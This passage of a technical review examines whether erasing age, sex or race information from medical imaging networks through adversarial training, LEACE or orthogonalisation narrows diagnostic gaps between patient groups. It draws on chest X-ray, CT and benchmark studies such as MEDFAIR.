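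Brown and colleagues count an effect of the attribute as a shortcut if it worsens fairness without considerably improving performance. They chose this definition because age can be a legitimate clue to disease. The developer has to judge what counts as a considerable improvement.

### Later experiments

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly changed the encoding or the training data in a few large steps rather than 25 small ones. They support the finding that the training data largely determine whether a network uses an attribute. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) compared ordinary and deliberately biased sets of brain scans and found that both race and sex can become shortcuts in classifying Alzheimer's disease. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) tested sex as a possible shortcut for classifying pleural effusion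 in CheXpert and found that reliance on it depended on how strongly sex was correlated with the diagnosis in training.

Müller and Berens also compared remedies. They rebalanced the data by repeating images from under-represented combinations of sex and diagnosis, and they tested gradient reversal and several penalties that separate disease features from sex features. Combining rebalancing with a method that separates the features worked better than rebalancing alone. Removing sex information can therefore help even when the data are rebalanced, though the comparison measured classification performance and not the gap between women and men.

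The results in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) are harder to reconcile with a simple link between encoding and disparity. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues built training sets with chosen proportions of men and women, or of age groups. On each set they trained an ordinary, a multitask and an adversarial network, corresponding to zero, positive and negative λ. If disparity grew with encoding, the multitask network should have had the largest disparity and the adversarial network the smallest.

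Multitask and adversarial training both narrowed or closed the performance gap between the sexes when the training data were balanced or mostly female, but did little when the data were mostly male. One possible explanation is that any second task makes the network learn more general features, which is why Raumanns and colleagues treat multitask training as a remedy in its own right. They tested only three settings of λ, so their experiment cannot show whether the gap rises and falls between those settings. The networks did best on younger patients whatever the mix of the training data. As with acne, the age gap seems to have a cause other than an imbalance between groups.

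*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that removing age information can narrow the underdiagnosis gap. Askari and Golnari used LEACE to erase the linear signal for age, race and sex from frozen representations of CheXpert images, then trained new disease classifiers on what remained. The representations came from Rad-DINO and from BiomedCLIP, a model pretrained on biomedical images and captions. The table gives the underdiagnosis gap in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

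| Comparison | BiomedCLIP, before / after | Rad-DINO, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 versus 60 to 80 | 16.7 / 5.4 | 13.6 / 10.1 |
| 40 to 60 versus 60 to 80 | 8.6 / 3.5 | 6.9 / 5.1 |
| Black versus White | 9.5 / 4.4 | 10.6 / 9.6 |

The gap for patients under 40 shrank in every run, while AUROC fell by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for Rad-DINO. The race results were inconclusive because the confidence interval for the BiomedCLIP change included zero and the Rad-DINO gap barely changed. For patients over 80, the BiomedCLIP gap reversed, from 2.7 points less underdiagnosis than the 60-to-80 group to 3.5 points more. The reported gaps do not show whether younger patients had fewer missed diagnoses or patients aged 60 to 80 had more.

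These results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, who removed age along with two heart conditions and found that the age gap did not narrow. But Kim and colleagues measured AUROC, which stays the same when all scores in a group shift equally, whereas Askari and Golnari counted errors at a shared threshold. Askari and Golnari also erased three attributes together, so their experiment does not show that erasing age alone caused the improvement.

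Another approach changes the images and leaves the trained classifier unchanged. Vigneshwaran et al. (2025), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification Through Counterfactual Analysis*, removed signs of an attribute from the images and measured how much a disease classifier's performance changed. Removing signs of the scan site lowered performance to 0.65. They conclude that the classifier had gained 9% by recognising the site. Removing signs of sex changed performance by only 0.004. Editing the images avoids the side effects of retraining with a different λ, but it works only if the edit removes all signs of sex and leaves the signs of disease intact.

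## Probing debiased models: what survives and what happens to the gap

An adversary may do no better than chance during training because the shared network keeps changing how it encodes group membership. As an extreme hypothetical example, suppose one entry of z is 1 for group A and −1 for group B. Once the adversary has learned that a positive value means group A, the shared network can swap the two signs, then swap them back after the adversary adjusts. Averaged over training, the adversary is right about half the time, even though z reveals each patient's group before and after every swap.

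The frozen-network test avoids this problem by fitting a new probe after the network's training ends. The representations no longer change, so the probe can train for as long as necessary.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on networks that classified Twitter messages by sentiment or by whether they mentioned another user. The groups were equal in size, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the sentiment networks, the adversary's accuracy for race (which the dataset infers from dialect and location) fell to 49%, but a new probe with the same design, trained and tested on the same messages, reached 56%. Without adversarial training, a probe reached 64.5%, so adversarial training reduced the probe's margin over chance by more than half. For gender, probe accuracy fell from 60.1% to 58.5%, which reduced the margin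 by only about a sixth.

Larger adversaries, stronger penalties and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed all the demographic information. With penalty weights above 5, the networks no longer learned the main task.

The result also depends on the type of probe, because a linear probe can miss the same nonlinear patterns that a linear adversary misses. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh and colleagues therefore fitted five probes to each representation (logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three neural networks) and reported the highest AUROC. Even if all five perform at chance, a different probe might detect the attribute.

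### Linear erasure of frozen representations

Adversarial training requires access to the shared network. Developers who have only its frozen representations can use linear erasure, which removes the attribute with a single calculation.

One form, orthogonalisation, is the regression method Kim and colleagues used. It shifts each group's representations so that the group averages match, and it needs the recorded attributes of every new patient.

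LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*, needs the attributes only when a developer fits it. It then applies the same formula to every patient:

z′ = z − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (z − μ)

Here μ is the average representation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the entries vary together. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales z so that it varies equally in all directions. P then picks out the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and the formula removes that direction. For example, if z has two uncorrelated entries and the groups' averages differ only in the first, LEACE sets everyone's first entry to the overall average. Orthogonalisation would shift the first entry by a different amount in each group and keep the variation within groups.

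Both methods make the group averages equal. As He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, this is exactly the condition under which no linear probe can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess. A standard linear probe fitted to the same data as LEACE must therefore have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence about new patients or nonlinear probes. For example, if the first entry is always close to 0 in group A and close to 2 or −2 in group B, the averages can match while the entry's absolute value still reveals the group.

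Orthogonalisation can even add group information to a representation. Suppose z has one entry, equal to 1 for scans with pleural effusion and 0 for the others, so it contains no information about race beyond the diagnosis. The average is 0.27 for White patients and 0.17 for Black patients, the labelled prevalences in the MIMIC-CXR test set. Orthogonalisation subtracts these averages:

| | White | Black |
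|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| No effusion | −0.27 | −0.17 |

Both groups now average zero, so a linear probe fails. But each of the four combinations has its own value, so a nonlinear probe can identify every patient's race. Real representations vary far more among similar patients, and that variation would hide most of a shift of 0.1. The effect should be stronger when the attribute and the diagnosis are more closely linked.

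He and colleagues found such an effect in chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The diagnosis was pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a nonlinear probe detected the tube more easily after orthogonalisation, with an AUROC 0.07 to 0.14 higher than on the original representations.

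LEACE lowered this AUROC from 0.87 to 0.77 on Rad-DINO, but it also reduced the AUROC of a linear pneumothorax classifier from 0.907 to 0.731, because the direction it removed contained much of the information about the diagnosis. A nonlinear classifier's AUROC fell by only 0.021. He and colleagues then changed LEACE to remove only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis, as CDANN does for adversarial training. The linear classifier's AUROC recovered to 0.865, with almost no change in how well the nonlinear probe could detect the tube. Race and sex are usually much less closely tied to a diagnosis than a chest tube is to pneumothorax, so erasing them should reduce diagnostic performance less.

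### Earlier reports of successful removal

Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, applied orthogonalisation to representations from three chest X-ray networks. They concluded that nobody could recover age, sex or race afterwards. In the clearest case, the AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.507 for sex and from 0.871 to 0.509 for distinguishing Black patients from the others. All the probes were linear, so these results show only that the removal worked against linear probes, which it was designed to defeat.

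A second check, in which Weber and colleagues regressed the disease scores on age, sex and race, has the same weakness. Before removal, being Black rather than White was associated with 50% lower odds of pleural effusion in one model's predictions. Afterwards, every coefficient was 0 with a p-value of 1, but the method guarantees that result. A zero coefficient for race is not clearly fairer either, since effusion labels are less common among Black patients.

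Weber and colleagues measured disparities by comparing each group's AUROC with the overall AUROC. Most of these differences shrank. For pleural effusion, one group's AUROC went from 12.5% below the overall value to 7.8% below. The MIMIC-CXR test set had only 257 patients, 45 of them Black and seven Asian, so chance could account for changes of this size. Weber and colleagues did not compare missed diagnoses at a shared threshold. Average AUROC across findings fell from 0.789 to 0.778 for one model and changed little or rose for the others. They acknowledge that disparities remained and leave nonlinear removal to future work.

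In *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025), Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues used an adversary to remove age and sex information from the representations of 3D lung CT scans. Their network compresses each representation from 1,408 numbers to 500 and learns to reconstruct the original, while the adversary tries to predict age and sex from the compressed version. They tested it on 2,199 people from a US lung cancer screening trial.

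Zheng and colleagues report that their method effectively eliminated the demographic information, but their own linear probe could still predict sex. Its AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.669, which is still well above chance. The average error in predicting age rose from 2.7 to 4.2 years. Since everyone in the trial was between 55 and 74, guessing the same age for everyone may give a similar error. They did not use nonlinear probes or test for race.

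They also measured the difference in true positive rates for predicting lung cancer, which shrank for both sex and age. Accuracy at one year was 98.6% before and after removal, but accuracy means little when few people develop cancer. The AUROC, a better measure here, rose slightly.

Zheng and colleagues also corrupted the cancer labels of one sex in the training data. With the original representations, the difference in true positive rates between the sexes approached 100 percentage points. With the debiased ones, it stayed below 5 points when men's labels were corrupted. Debiasing evidently made it harder for the classifier to treat the sexes differently, although a small difference could also mean that it missed cancers equally often in both.

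### DANN and CDANN on CheXpert

Later tests on X-rays used nonlinear probes and found much more surviving information. Parikh and colleagues tried to hide patients' sex by training DANN and CDANN on CheXpert at eight adversary strengths, with five random starting points, but neither method succeeded. The table shows the averages for edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly, with gaps in percentage points.

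| Diagnosis and method | Diagnostic AUROC | AUROC for sex | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema, DANN | 0.842 | 0.950 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Edema, CDANN | 0.845 | 0.952 | 11.1 | 7.4 |
| Cardiomegaly, DANN | 0.842 | 0.947 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Cardiomegaly, CDANN | 0.843 | 0.944 | 10.5 | 7.8 |

DANN had fairly small gaps even though a probe could identify patients' sex almost perfectly, and the same happened with atelectasis. A small gap is therefore not evidence that a method has removed the attribute. Parikh and colleagues also report that gaps sometimes shrank, even to zero, because the diagnoses had become worse.

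DANN's equalized odds gap was less than half as large as CDANN's for both diagnoses, even though CDANN is the method that aims for equalized odds. The gaps varied considerably between runs, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, the ranking suggests that DANN's gaps narrowed for some reason other than the invariance it was designed to produce.

### The diagnostic cost of stronger erasure

Parikh and colleagues then tested 51 configurations for removing sex from the representation, training each one once on edema. One configuration gave every patient the same output, which reveals nothing about sex but is useless for diagnosis. The table shows the other 50.

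| Method | Configurations | AUROC for sex | Diagnostic AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 0.961 | 0.840 |
| LEACE | 2 | 0.962–0.963 | 0.836–0.838 |
| LEACE after a random nonlinear transformation | 3 | 0.831–0.905 | 0.818–0.836 |
| LEOPARD (kernel-based erasure) | 3 | 0.834–0.876 | 0.829–0.834 |
| Matching the groups' means and covariances | 2 | 0.650–0.853 | 0.832–0.839 |
| Compressing the representation | 5 | 0.554–0.886 | 0.833–0.838 |
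| Learned fair representations | 3 | 0.610–0.758 | 0.834–0.836 |
| Normalizing flows | 6 | 0.561–0.854 | 0.771–0.838 |
| Several adversaries at once | 3 | 0.521–0.771 | 0.812–0.828 |
| Penalties on statistical dependence (MMD, HSIC) | 10 | 0.514–0.650 | 0.774–0.819 |
| Random noise plus an MMD penalty | 3 | 0.502–0.536 | 0.804–0.806 |
| Obliviator (erasure after training) | 3 | 0.500–0.514 | 0.749–0.759 |
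| Hiding sex only in the disease score | 6 | 0.510–0.517 | 0.825–0.837 |

LEACE left sex as easy to predict as before. Applying it after a random nonlinear transformation brought linear probes close to chance, but nonlinear probes still reached at least 0.83.

The methods that brought probe performance close to chance also lowered the diagnostic AUROC. Obliviator lowered it by 0.08 to 0.09, and the MMD and HSIC penalties lowered it by 0.02 to 0.07. Only one setting of each penalty met the researchers' criterion for removal. The strongest combination of adversaries met the criterion on the test patients but not on the development patients. The noise-based method met it only when the probe received a single sample of each patient's representation. When a probe could average several samples, the noise cancelled out and sex became predictable again.

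Hiding sex only in the disease score lowered AUROC by 0.003 to 0.015. This leaves the backbone unchanged, so the representation still encodes sex, but a patient's result depends on the score. If the aim is equal treatment rather than privacy, erasing sex from the whole representation may sacrifice diagnostic accuracy unnecessarily. Each configuration was trained only once, so small differences in AUROC could be due to chance, and Parikh and colleagues do not report fairness gaps for these configurations.

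### When stronger removal widens the gap again

For their main experiments, Parikh and colleagues chose normalizing flows, trained transformations that bring the groups' distributions together. The flows had not met the strict criterion for removal, but they let the researchers compare marginal and class-conditional invariance with the same method. To increase the difference in prevalence, the researchers deleted half of the positive images from women in both the training and test data, which left 20.5% of women's images and 30.9% of men's in the test set positive for edema. The table gives averages over three runs, with gaps in percentage points.

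| Training | Diagnostic AUROC | AUROC for sex | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.839 | 0.978 | 14.7 | 10.2 | 1.3 |
| Marginal, moderate | 0.835 | 0.631 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| Marginal, strong | 0.830 | 0.623 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 10.1 |
| Class-conditional, strong | 0.834 | 0.596 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 7.2 |

The calibration gap is the difference between the sexes in how far the average score falls from the actual rate of edema. After strong marginal removal, the classifier overstated women's risk by an average of 6.9 points and understated men's by 3.2. Parikh and colleagues warn about this new bias. The classifier has to treat women as sicker than they are to flag equal shares of both sexes when the disease is less common in women.

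The equalized odds gap fell from 10.2 to 1.9 points under moderate removal, then rose to 4.8 under strong removal. The gap for cardiomegaly followed the same pattern, at 9.2, 1.0 and 5.1 points. The moderate setting removed nearly as much information about sex as the strong one, so most of the benefit came without bringing the groups to full parity. Parikh and colleagues suggest earlier studies may have found benefits because their methods failed to remove the attribute completely. The X-ray results fit that explanation, though they don't test it on those earlier models.

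The evidence that removal makes error rates less equal comes mainly from tabular data rather than images. In Dutch census data, where the task was to predict occupational level, strong marginal removal widened the equalized odds gap between men and women from 5 to 31 points and lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. The gap widened in four of the five tabular datasets. On both X-ray tasks, the gap was about half its original size even under the strongest removal, so the new bias there was that the same score meant different things for different groups, not that their error rates differed more.

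Class-conditional removal did better on error rates in the X-ray data and lowered AUROC by only about 0.005. It also made sex nearly undetectable in the edema score. Among patients with the same diagnosis, probes of the score reached an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.61 after ordinary training. Probes of the representation still reached about 0.59. Class-conditional removal left a smaller calibration gap than strong marginal removal did, but the gap was still more than five times as large as after ordinary training. This would matter more to a hospital that reads scores as probabilities than to one that uses only positive and negative results.

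### Foundation models after LEACE

In the LEACE experiment that narrowed the underdiagnosis gap for younger patients, Askari and Golnari also tested how well linear probes and probes with one hidden layer could recover age, race and sex after erasure. The table gives AUROCs before and after erasure.

| Attribute | BiomedCLIP, linear | BiomedCLIP, nonlinear | Rad-DINO, linear | Rad-DINO, nonlinear |
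|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.746 / 0.442 | 0.820 / 0.561 | 0.872 / 0.511 | 0.853 / 0.692 |
| Race | 0.704 / 0.512 | 0.683 / 0.591 | 0.802 / 0.541 | 0.804 / 0.666 |
| Sex | 0.893 / 0.564 | 0.914 / 0.794 | 0.998 / 0.683 | 0.998 / 0.994 |

On Rad-DINO, the nonlinear probe still identified sex almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994. The linear probe also stayed above chance, at 0.683. Askari and Golnari suggest this is because they fitted LEACE to individual images but the probes to each patient's average.

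Rad-DINO encoded sex more strongly than the other attributes, yet the underdiagnosis gap between women and men was close to zero before and after erasure. Race was harder to predict, but the gap between Black and White patients was about 10 points.

The underdiagnosis gap for patients under 40 shrank by 11.3 points on BiomedCLIP (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 15.3) but by only 3.5 on Rad-DINO. Age was also easier to recover from Rad-DINO after erasure, which would explain the smaller improvement if the disease classifiers were using age. But two models are too few to establish this, and they differ in many other ways.

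The gap between Black and White patients on Rad-DINO barely changed. One possible reason is that the disease classifiers, which were small neural networks, used nonlinear information about race that LEACE had left behind. Alternatively, the gap may come from something that erasing race would not change, such as label errors or differences in how hospitals take the images. Telling these explanations apart would require a method that also removes the nonlinear information while keeping enough diagnostic information for a fair comparison.

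The age result also needs confirmation on new patients. Askari and Golnari fitted LEACE to all the sampled patients, including those in the test set, because they wanted to study the effect of erasure rather than build a deployable tool. A hospital would have to fit it to past patients and apply it to new ones, whose group averages would match only approximately. The confidence intervals come from just three runs. Each classifier applied one threshold per finding to all age groups, so separate thresholds for each group might have narrowed the gap without erasure.

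## Trials and benchmarks on patients from the training hospitals

Most researchers test adversarial training by training an ordinary network and a debiased one on images from the same hospital, then comparing the gaps between groups on other patients from that hospital. Ordinary networks usually have gaps in this setting. According to MIT, Yang and colleagues found them in most of the networks they trained on Boston chest X-rays. The futility proof casts doubt on removing race and sex information in this setting, but it doesn't cover gaps between groups, so only experiments can show whether those gaps shrink and which patients gain or lose.

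### Trials that target race

*Two-step adversarial debiasing with partial learning* (Correa, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the first trials, which used chest X-rays and mammograms from Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. Each round of training first teaches the network to predict both the diagnosis and the patient's race, as in plain multitask training, and then applies only the reversed race gradient.

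They retrained either the whole network this way (full debiasing) or only some layers (partial debiasing). For partial debiasing, they switched off a tenth of the filters in one layer at a time and chose the layers where this hurt race prediction most. A later version uses concept activation vectors to choose the layers. These vectors are directions in a layer's output that separate images with some property, here the patient's race, from images without it.

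Correa and colleagues divided each group's true positive rate by that of White patients and counted a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair. On the 137,985 chest X-rays, the ordinary network already met this standard for three of the four labels. The exception was edema, for which partial debiasing moved the ratio from 1.33 to 1.11. The AUROC for edema fell from 0.898 to 0.883, and the share of positive results that were correct fell from 50% to 46%.

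The mammogram task was to grade the density of breast tissue, not to find cancer. The ordinary network had large disparities for Black and Asian women. Full debiasing made the grading worse and left the disparities mostly unchanged. Partial debiasing reduced the disparity for Black women and lowered the ratio for Asian women with low-density breasts from 3.37 to 1.67. But the network's true positive rate for the lowest density grade fell from 86% to 68% across all women.

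These ratios are hard to interpret. A true positive rate can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 3.37 would require a rate below 30% for White women. Yet the network found 77% to 86% of the cases in the two low-density grades overall, and nearly half of the patients were White. Correa and colleagues may have divided the rates the other way round, in which case the direction of the edema disparity is uncertain too. The groups were also small, with about 370 women in the lowest density grade of the test set, probably fewer than 30 of them Asian. The results have no confidence intervals.

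Belhadj, Park and colleagues (2024) tested gradient reversal on MIMIC-CXR in *Positive-Sum Fairness*, measuring the largest difference in AUROC between any two of five racial groups. Gradient reversal narrowed this gap for lung lesions and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but left it about the same for pneumonia and pleural effusion. A plain multitask network had no consistent effect on the gap, and its AUROC was lower than the ordinary network's for every finding except pneumonia.

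Belhadj and colleagues also checked whether any group lost out. For each group k, they subtracted the ordinary network's AUROC from the new network's and took the smallest result:

min over k of [AUROC_new(k) − AUROC_ordinary(k)]

A negative value means that at least one group is worse off. For lung lesions, gradient reversal narrowed the gap, but the value was negative. A third network, which received the patient's race as an input, raised every group's AUROC compared with the ordinary network. It also widened the gap for lung lesions, so it was the least fair choice judged by the gap alone.

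Chance could account for some of these differences. The test set had 3,403 images, and Belhadj and colleagues included any group with at least five positive and five negative cases. With five positive cases and 200 negative ones, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.12, so a single small group can determine the size of the gap.

### When one gap closes and another opens

The largest apparent success for an adversary in a recent trial was in reducing a performance gap between men and women. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026) trained networks to detect pneumonia and tested them on 1,000 patients, 250 sick and 250 healthy of each sex. They trained each type of network five times and averaged the scores. The ordinary network's AUROC was 0.045 higher for men than for women. An adversary alone reduced this gap to 0.003, and balancing the number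 of men and women in training reduced it to 0.027.

The first figure, a gap of 0.003, is close to perfect equality, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.044 to 0.049, which includes the ordinary network's gap. The size of the gap also doesn't show whether women's results improved or men's got worse.

Haupt and colleagues report that their full method, which combines the adversary with balanced sampling, had the highest overall AUROC (0.864, compared with 0.859 for ordinary training) and an AUROC gap of 0.026.

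| | Men, ordinary | Women, ordinary | Men, full method | Women, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detected (of 250) | 205 | 200 | 215 | 201 |
| False alarms (of 250) | 55 | 73 | 63 | 69 |
| AUROC | 0.882 | 0.837 | 0.878 | 0.851 |

The gap in false alarms between women and men shrank from 18 patients to 6 because men had 8 more false alarms and women had 4 fewer. The gap in detected cases grew from 5 patients to 14, or from 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points, because nearly all the newly detected patients were men.

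Among men, detections and false alarms both rose while AUROC barely changed, as would happen if the threshold for men were lowered. The method therefore seems to have shifted men's scores relative to the shared threshold more than it improved the network's ability to tell sick men from healthy ones. The confidence intervals for all the remaining gaps included zero, so the trial can't establish that the detection gap widened. It does illustrate that a method can appear to succeed on false alarms and fail on missed disease in the same patients.

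Closing a gap between two groups can also affect subgroups that the training objective doesn't distinguish. In *Disproportionate Subgroup Impacts and Other Challenges of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*, Stanley, Wilms and Forkert (2022) used adversarial training to equalise errors between Black and White adolescents in a model that classifies sex from brain MRI scans. The errors became more equal, but accuracy fell substantially in the groups for which the model had performed best, and the effects were uneven across combinations of race, sex and income. Less accurate sex classification would not have harmed patients directly, but a diagnostic model trained the same way could distribute its errors just as unevenly.

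### Levelling down, group by group

In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) trained networks on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert with weights from 0.01 to 100 on the adversarial penalty and measured the results separately for each group. Their adversary receives the disease score and the true label, so the penalty targets equalized odds.

For "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR, large penalty weights made the true and false positive rates more similar across racial groups, but AUROC fell steeply and calibration became much worse. No weight improved AUROC for any group, and whenever the true positive rate rose, so did the false positive rate. Two other penalties, which directly match the groups' score distributions or average scores, had the same effect.

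Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained more than 7,000 networks for *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark of eleven training methods on ten collections of medical images. It gives per-group results for several kinds of adversary. The table gives AUROC × 100 for "no finding" in White and non-White patients, averaged over three training runs, with the worse-served group listed first.

| Method | CheXpert, two groups | Gap | MIMIC-CXR, two groups | Gap |
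|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.84 / 88.00 | 0.16 | 85.52 / 86.37 | 0.85 |
| LAFTR (adversary) | 87.98 / 88.02 | 0.04 | 85.67 / 86.42 | 0.75 |
| CFair (adversary within each diagnosis) | 87.73 / 87.79 | 0.06 | 85.53 / 86.23 | 0.70 |
| LNL (adversary) | 86.57 / 86.69 | 0.12 | 84.27 / 85.14 | 0.87 |
| Resampling | 87.66 / 87.82 | 0.16 | 85.31 / 86.19 | 0.88 |
| GroupDRO (worst-group training) | 85.99 / 86.64 | 0.65 | 84.90 / 85.70 | 0.80 |
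| SAM (ignores race) | 87.64 / 87.87 | 0.23 | 82.54 / 82.66 | 0.12 |
| SWAD (ignores race) | 88.65 / 88.86 | 0.21 | 86.38 / 87.26 | 0.88 |

On CheXpert, LNL reduced the gap from 0.16 to 0.12, but both groups lost about 1.3 points. SAM, which has no fairness term and never receives the patient's race, is an even clearer case of levelling down. On MIMIC-CXR, it cut the gap from 0.85 to 0.12, but only because the better-served group lost 3.7 points while the worse-served group lost 3.0.

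LAFTR avoided this problem, narrowing the gap on both collections while raising the AUROC of both groups by at most 0.15 points. SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many points in training, left the gaps roughly unchanged but raised both groups by 0.8 to 0.9 points. Patients in the worse-served group would therefore benefit far more from SWAD, which does not address race, than from LAFTR, the best adversarial method.

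The ordinary network's AUROC was already nearly equal across racial groups, so the other methods had little gap to close. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in AUROC or calibration between Black and White patients for "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR, but at a shared threshold the false positive rate was higher for Black patients. Comparing methods by AUROC can't show whether they reduce a gap in false positive rates.

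### Results across many datasets

Zong and colleagues tested whether any method was better in general by ranking all eleven on 18 combinations of image collection and attribute (age, sex, race or skin type). The images included skin photographs, eye scans, CT and brain MRI. They searched for good settings 20 times for each method and combination, and favoured networks with a high AUROC in the worst-served group. The table gives average ranks, from 1 (best) to 11 (worst).

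| Method | Overall AUROC | Worst group's AUROC | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.63 | 5.12 | 5.64 |
| LAFTR | 5.25 | 4.55 | 5.58 |
| CFair | 6.22 | 6.60 | 6.38 |
| LNL | 7.80 | 7.05 | 5.64 |
| Resampling | 5.52 | 6.13 | 7.49 |
| GroupDRO | 6.32 | 5.69 | 5.20 |
| SWAD | 2.80 | 2.79 | 6.41 |

No method was significantly better than ordinary training on any of the three measures. LAFTR, the best adversarial method, had a smaller gap than ordinary training in 8 of the 18 combinations and a larger one in 10. It raised the worst-served group's AUROC in 9 and lowered it in 9. A method with no general effect would produce about the same results, though LAFTR could still help with some tasks and harm others.

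The lack of significance is weaker evidence against these methods than it may seem. With 11 methods and 18 combinations, a difference is significant in the test that Zong and colleagues used only if average ranks differ by about 3.6 places. To beat ordinary training significantly on the worst group's AUROC, a method would have needed an average rank of about 1.5, which means coming first or second almost every time. SWAD may well be a real improvement that the test could not confirm. The average ranks of the adversarial methods give little reason to suspect that the test missed a benefit from them.

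Zong and colleagues suggest that the methods fail because each one targets a single source of bias, while real datasets combine several, such as label errors. A radiologist working with Zhang and colleagues read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the automatic program had labelled "no finding" and agreed with the label for only 64% of them. Agreement didn't differ significantly by race or sex, but it was lowest for patients over 80, for whom the networks also performed worst. If label errors cause that gap, hiding age from the network can't fix it.

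More recent benchmarking of a wider range of methods has reached much the same conclusion. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared LAFTR and other methods on seven image collections. Two were medical collections used for recognising malignant skin lesions, with age as the attribute in one and skin type in the other. Tan and colleagues first tuned ordinary training carefully, then required a new method to match its performance in every group.

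Most of the fairness methods did not reliably outperform ordinary training under these conditions. Combined data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of the images, did better and often improved both accuracy and fairness. These conclusions cover all seven collections, most of them ordinary photographs, so they are less specific to medicine than *MEDFAIR*'s. Tan and colleagues also judge harm by accuracy, which is a weak measure here because about 86% of the lesions in both medical collections are not malignant.

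### Resampling, worst-group training and thresholds

Resampling, the simplest of the remedies that leave the group information in place, repeats images from smaller groups so that every group appears equally often in training. Zhang and colleagues found that none of their other methods significantly outperformed it on any measure, and that in some cases it was better than ordinary training, especially on AUROC. In *MEDFAIR*, resampling ranked slightly below ordinary training. The two results are compatible because the differences in *MEDFAIR* were not significant and non-White patients, grouped together, already made up 44% of its CheXpert images.

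Resampling of this kind changes only how many images each group contributes. In MIMIC-CXR, 44% of Black patients' images and 35% of White patients' images have the "no finding" label, and repeating images at random within each group preserves those percentages. Race therefore still helps the network predict the label. Brown and colleagues nearly eliminated the age disparity in their effusion experiments with a different kind of balancing, which removed the association between age and diagnosis. The weak results for resampling in these benchmarks are not evidence against their method.

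Worst-group training targets the group with the highest loss, which should in principle protect the worst-served group without deliberately lowering the performance of the others. GroupDRO, the version in both benchmarks, multiplies each group's weight by e^(η · loss) after each batch of images, where η sets the speed, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.6 and 0.4, one update with η = 1 changes the weights to 0.55 and 0.45. GroupDRO didn't significantly improve the worst group's results in either benchmark. Its average gap rank in *MEDFAIR* was the best of eleven methods, but on CheXpert by race it lowered both groups' AUROC and widened the gap.

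A third option is to keep the network unchanged and adjust its decisions. Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt (2022), in *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods*, compared this with adversarial training on MIMIC-CXR. They started from trained networks and debiased them using the validation set, a separate set of images held back from training. One task was to detect pneumonia, where true positive rates differed by 14 points between White and Hispanic patients. The table gives averages over 20 random divisions of the data for two network designs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates.

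| Method | VGG-16, gap | VGG-16, balanced accuracy | ResNet-18, gap | ResNet-18, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 points | 73% | 14 points | 73% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 13 points | 70% | 14 points | 71% |
| Fine-tuning directly on the gap | 8 points | 71% | 11 points | 73% |
| Switching off the units that add most to the gap | 9 points | 71% | 11 points | 70% |
| Changing borderline decisions | 7 points | 65% | 7 points | 65% |
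| Equalized odds post-processing | 0 points | 70% | 1 point | 70% |

Adversarial fine-tuning lowered accuracy and barely changed the gap. In a second task, detecting an enlarged central chest area (the mediastinum and heart outline), it reduced the gap between the sexes only from 5 points to 4, while several other methods brought it close to zero. Marcinkevičs and colleagues attribute the poor results to overfitting, since the adversary had many weights to train and the pneumonia task had only about 1,000 validation images. The results are therefore stronger evidence against applying an adversary to a finished network with little data than against using one throughout training.

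Equalized odds post-processing was the only method that essentially removed the average gap for pneumonia. It requires each patient's group and randomly changes some results, with probabilities that depend on the group and the original result. Suppose the classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 24% in one group, and rates of 66% and 20% in the other. Changing 17.5% of the first group's positive results to negative would lower its rates to 66% and about 20%. This would equalize the groups' error rates, but 14 more of every 100 sick patients in the first group would go undiagnosed, with no improvement for the second group.

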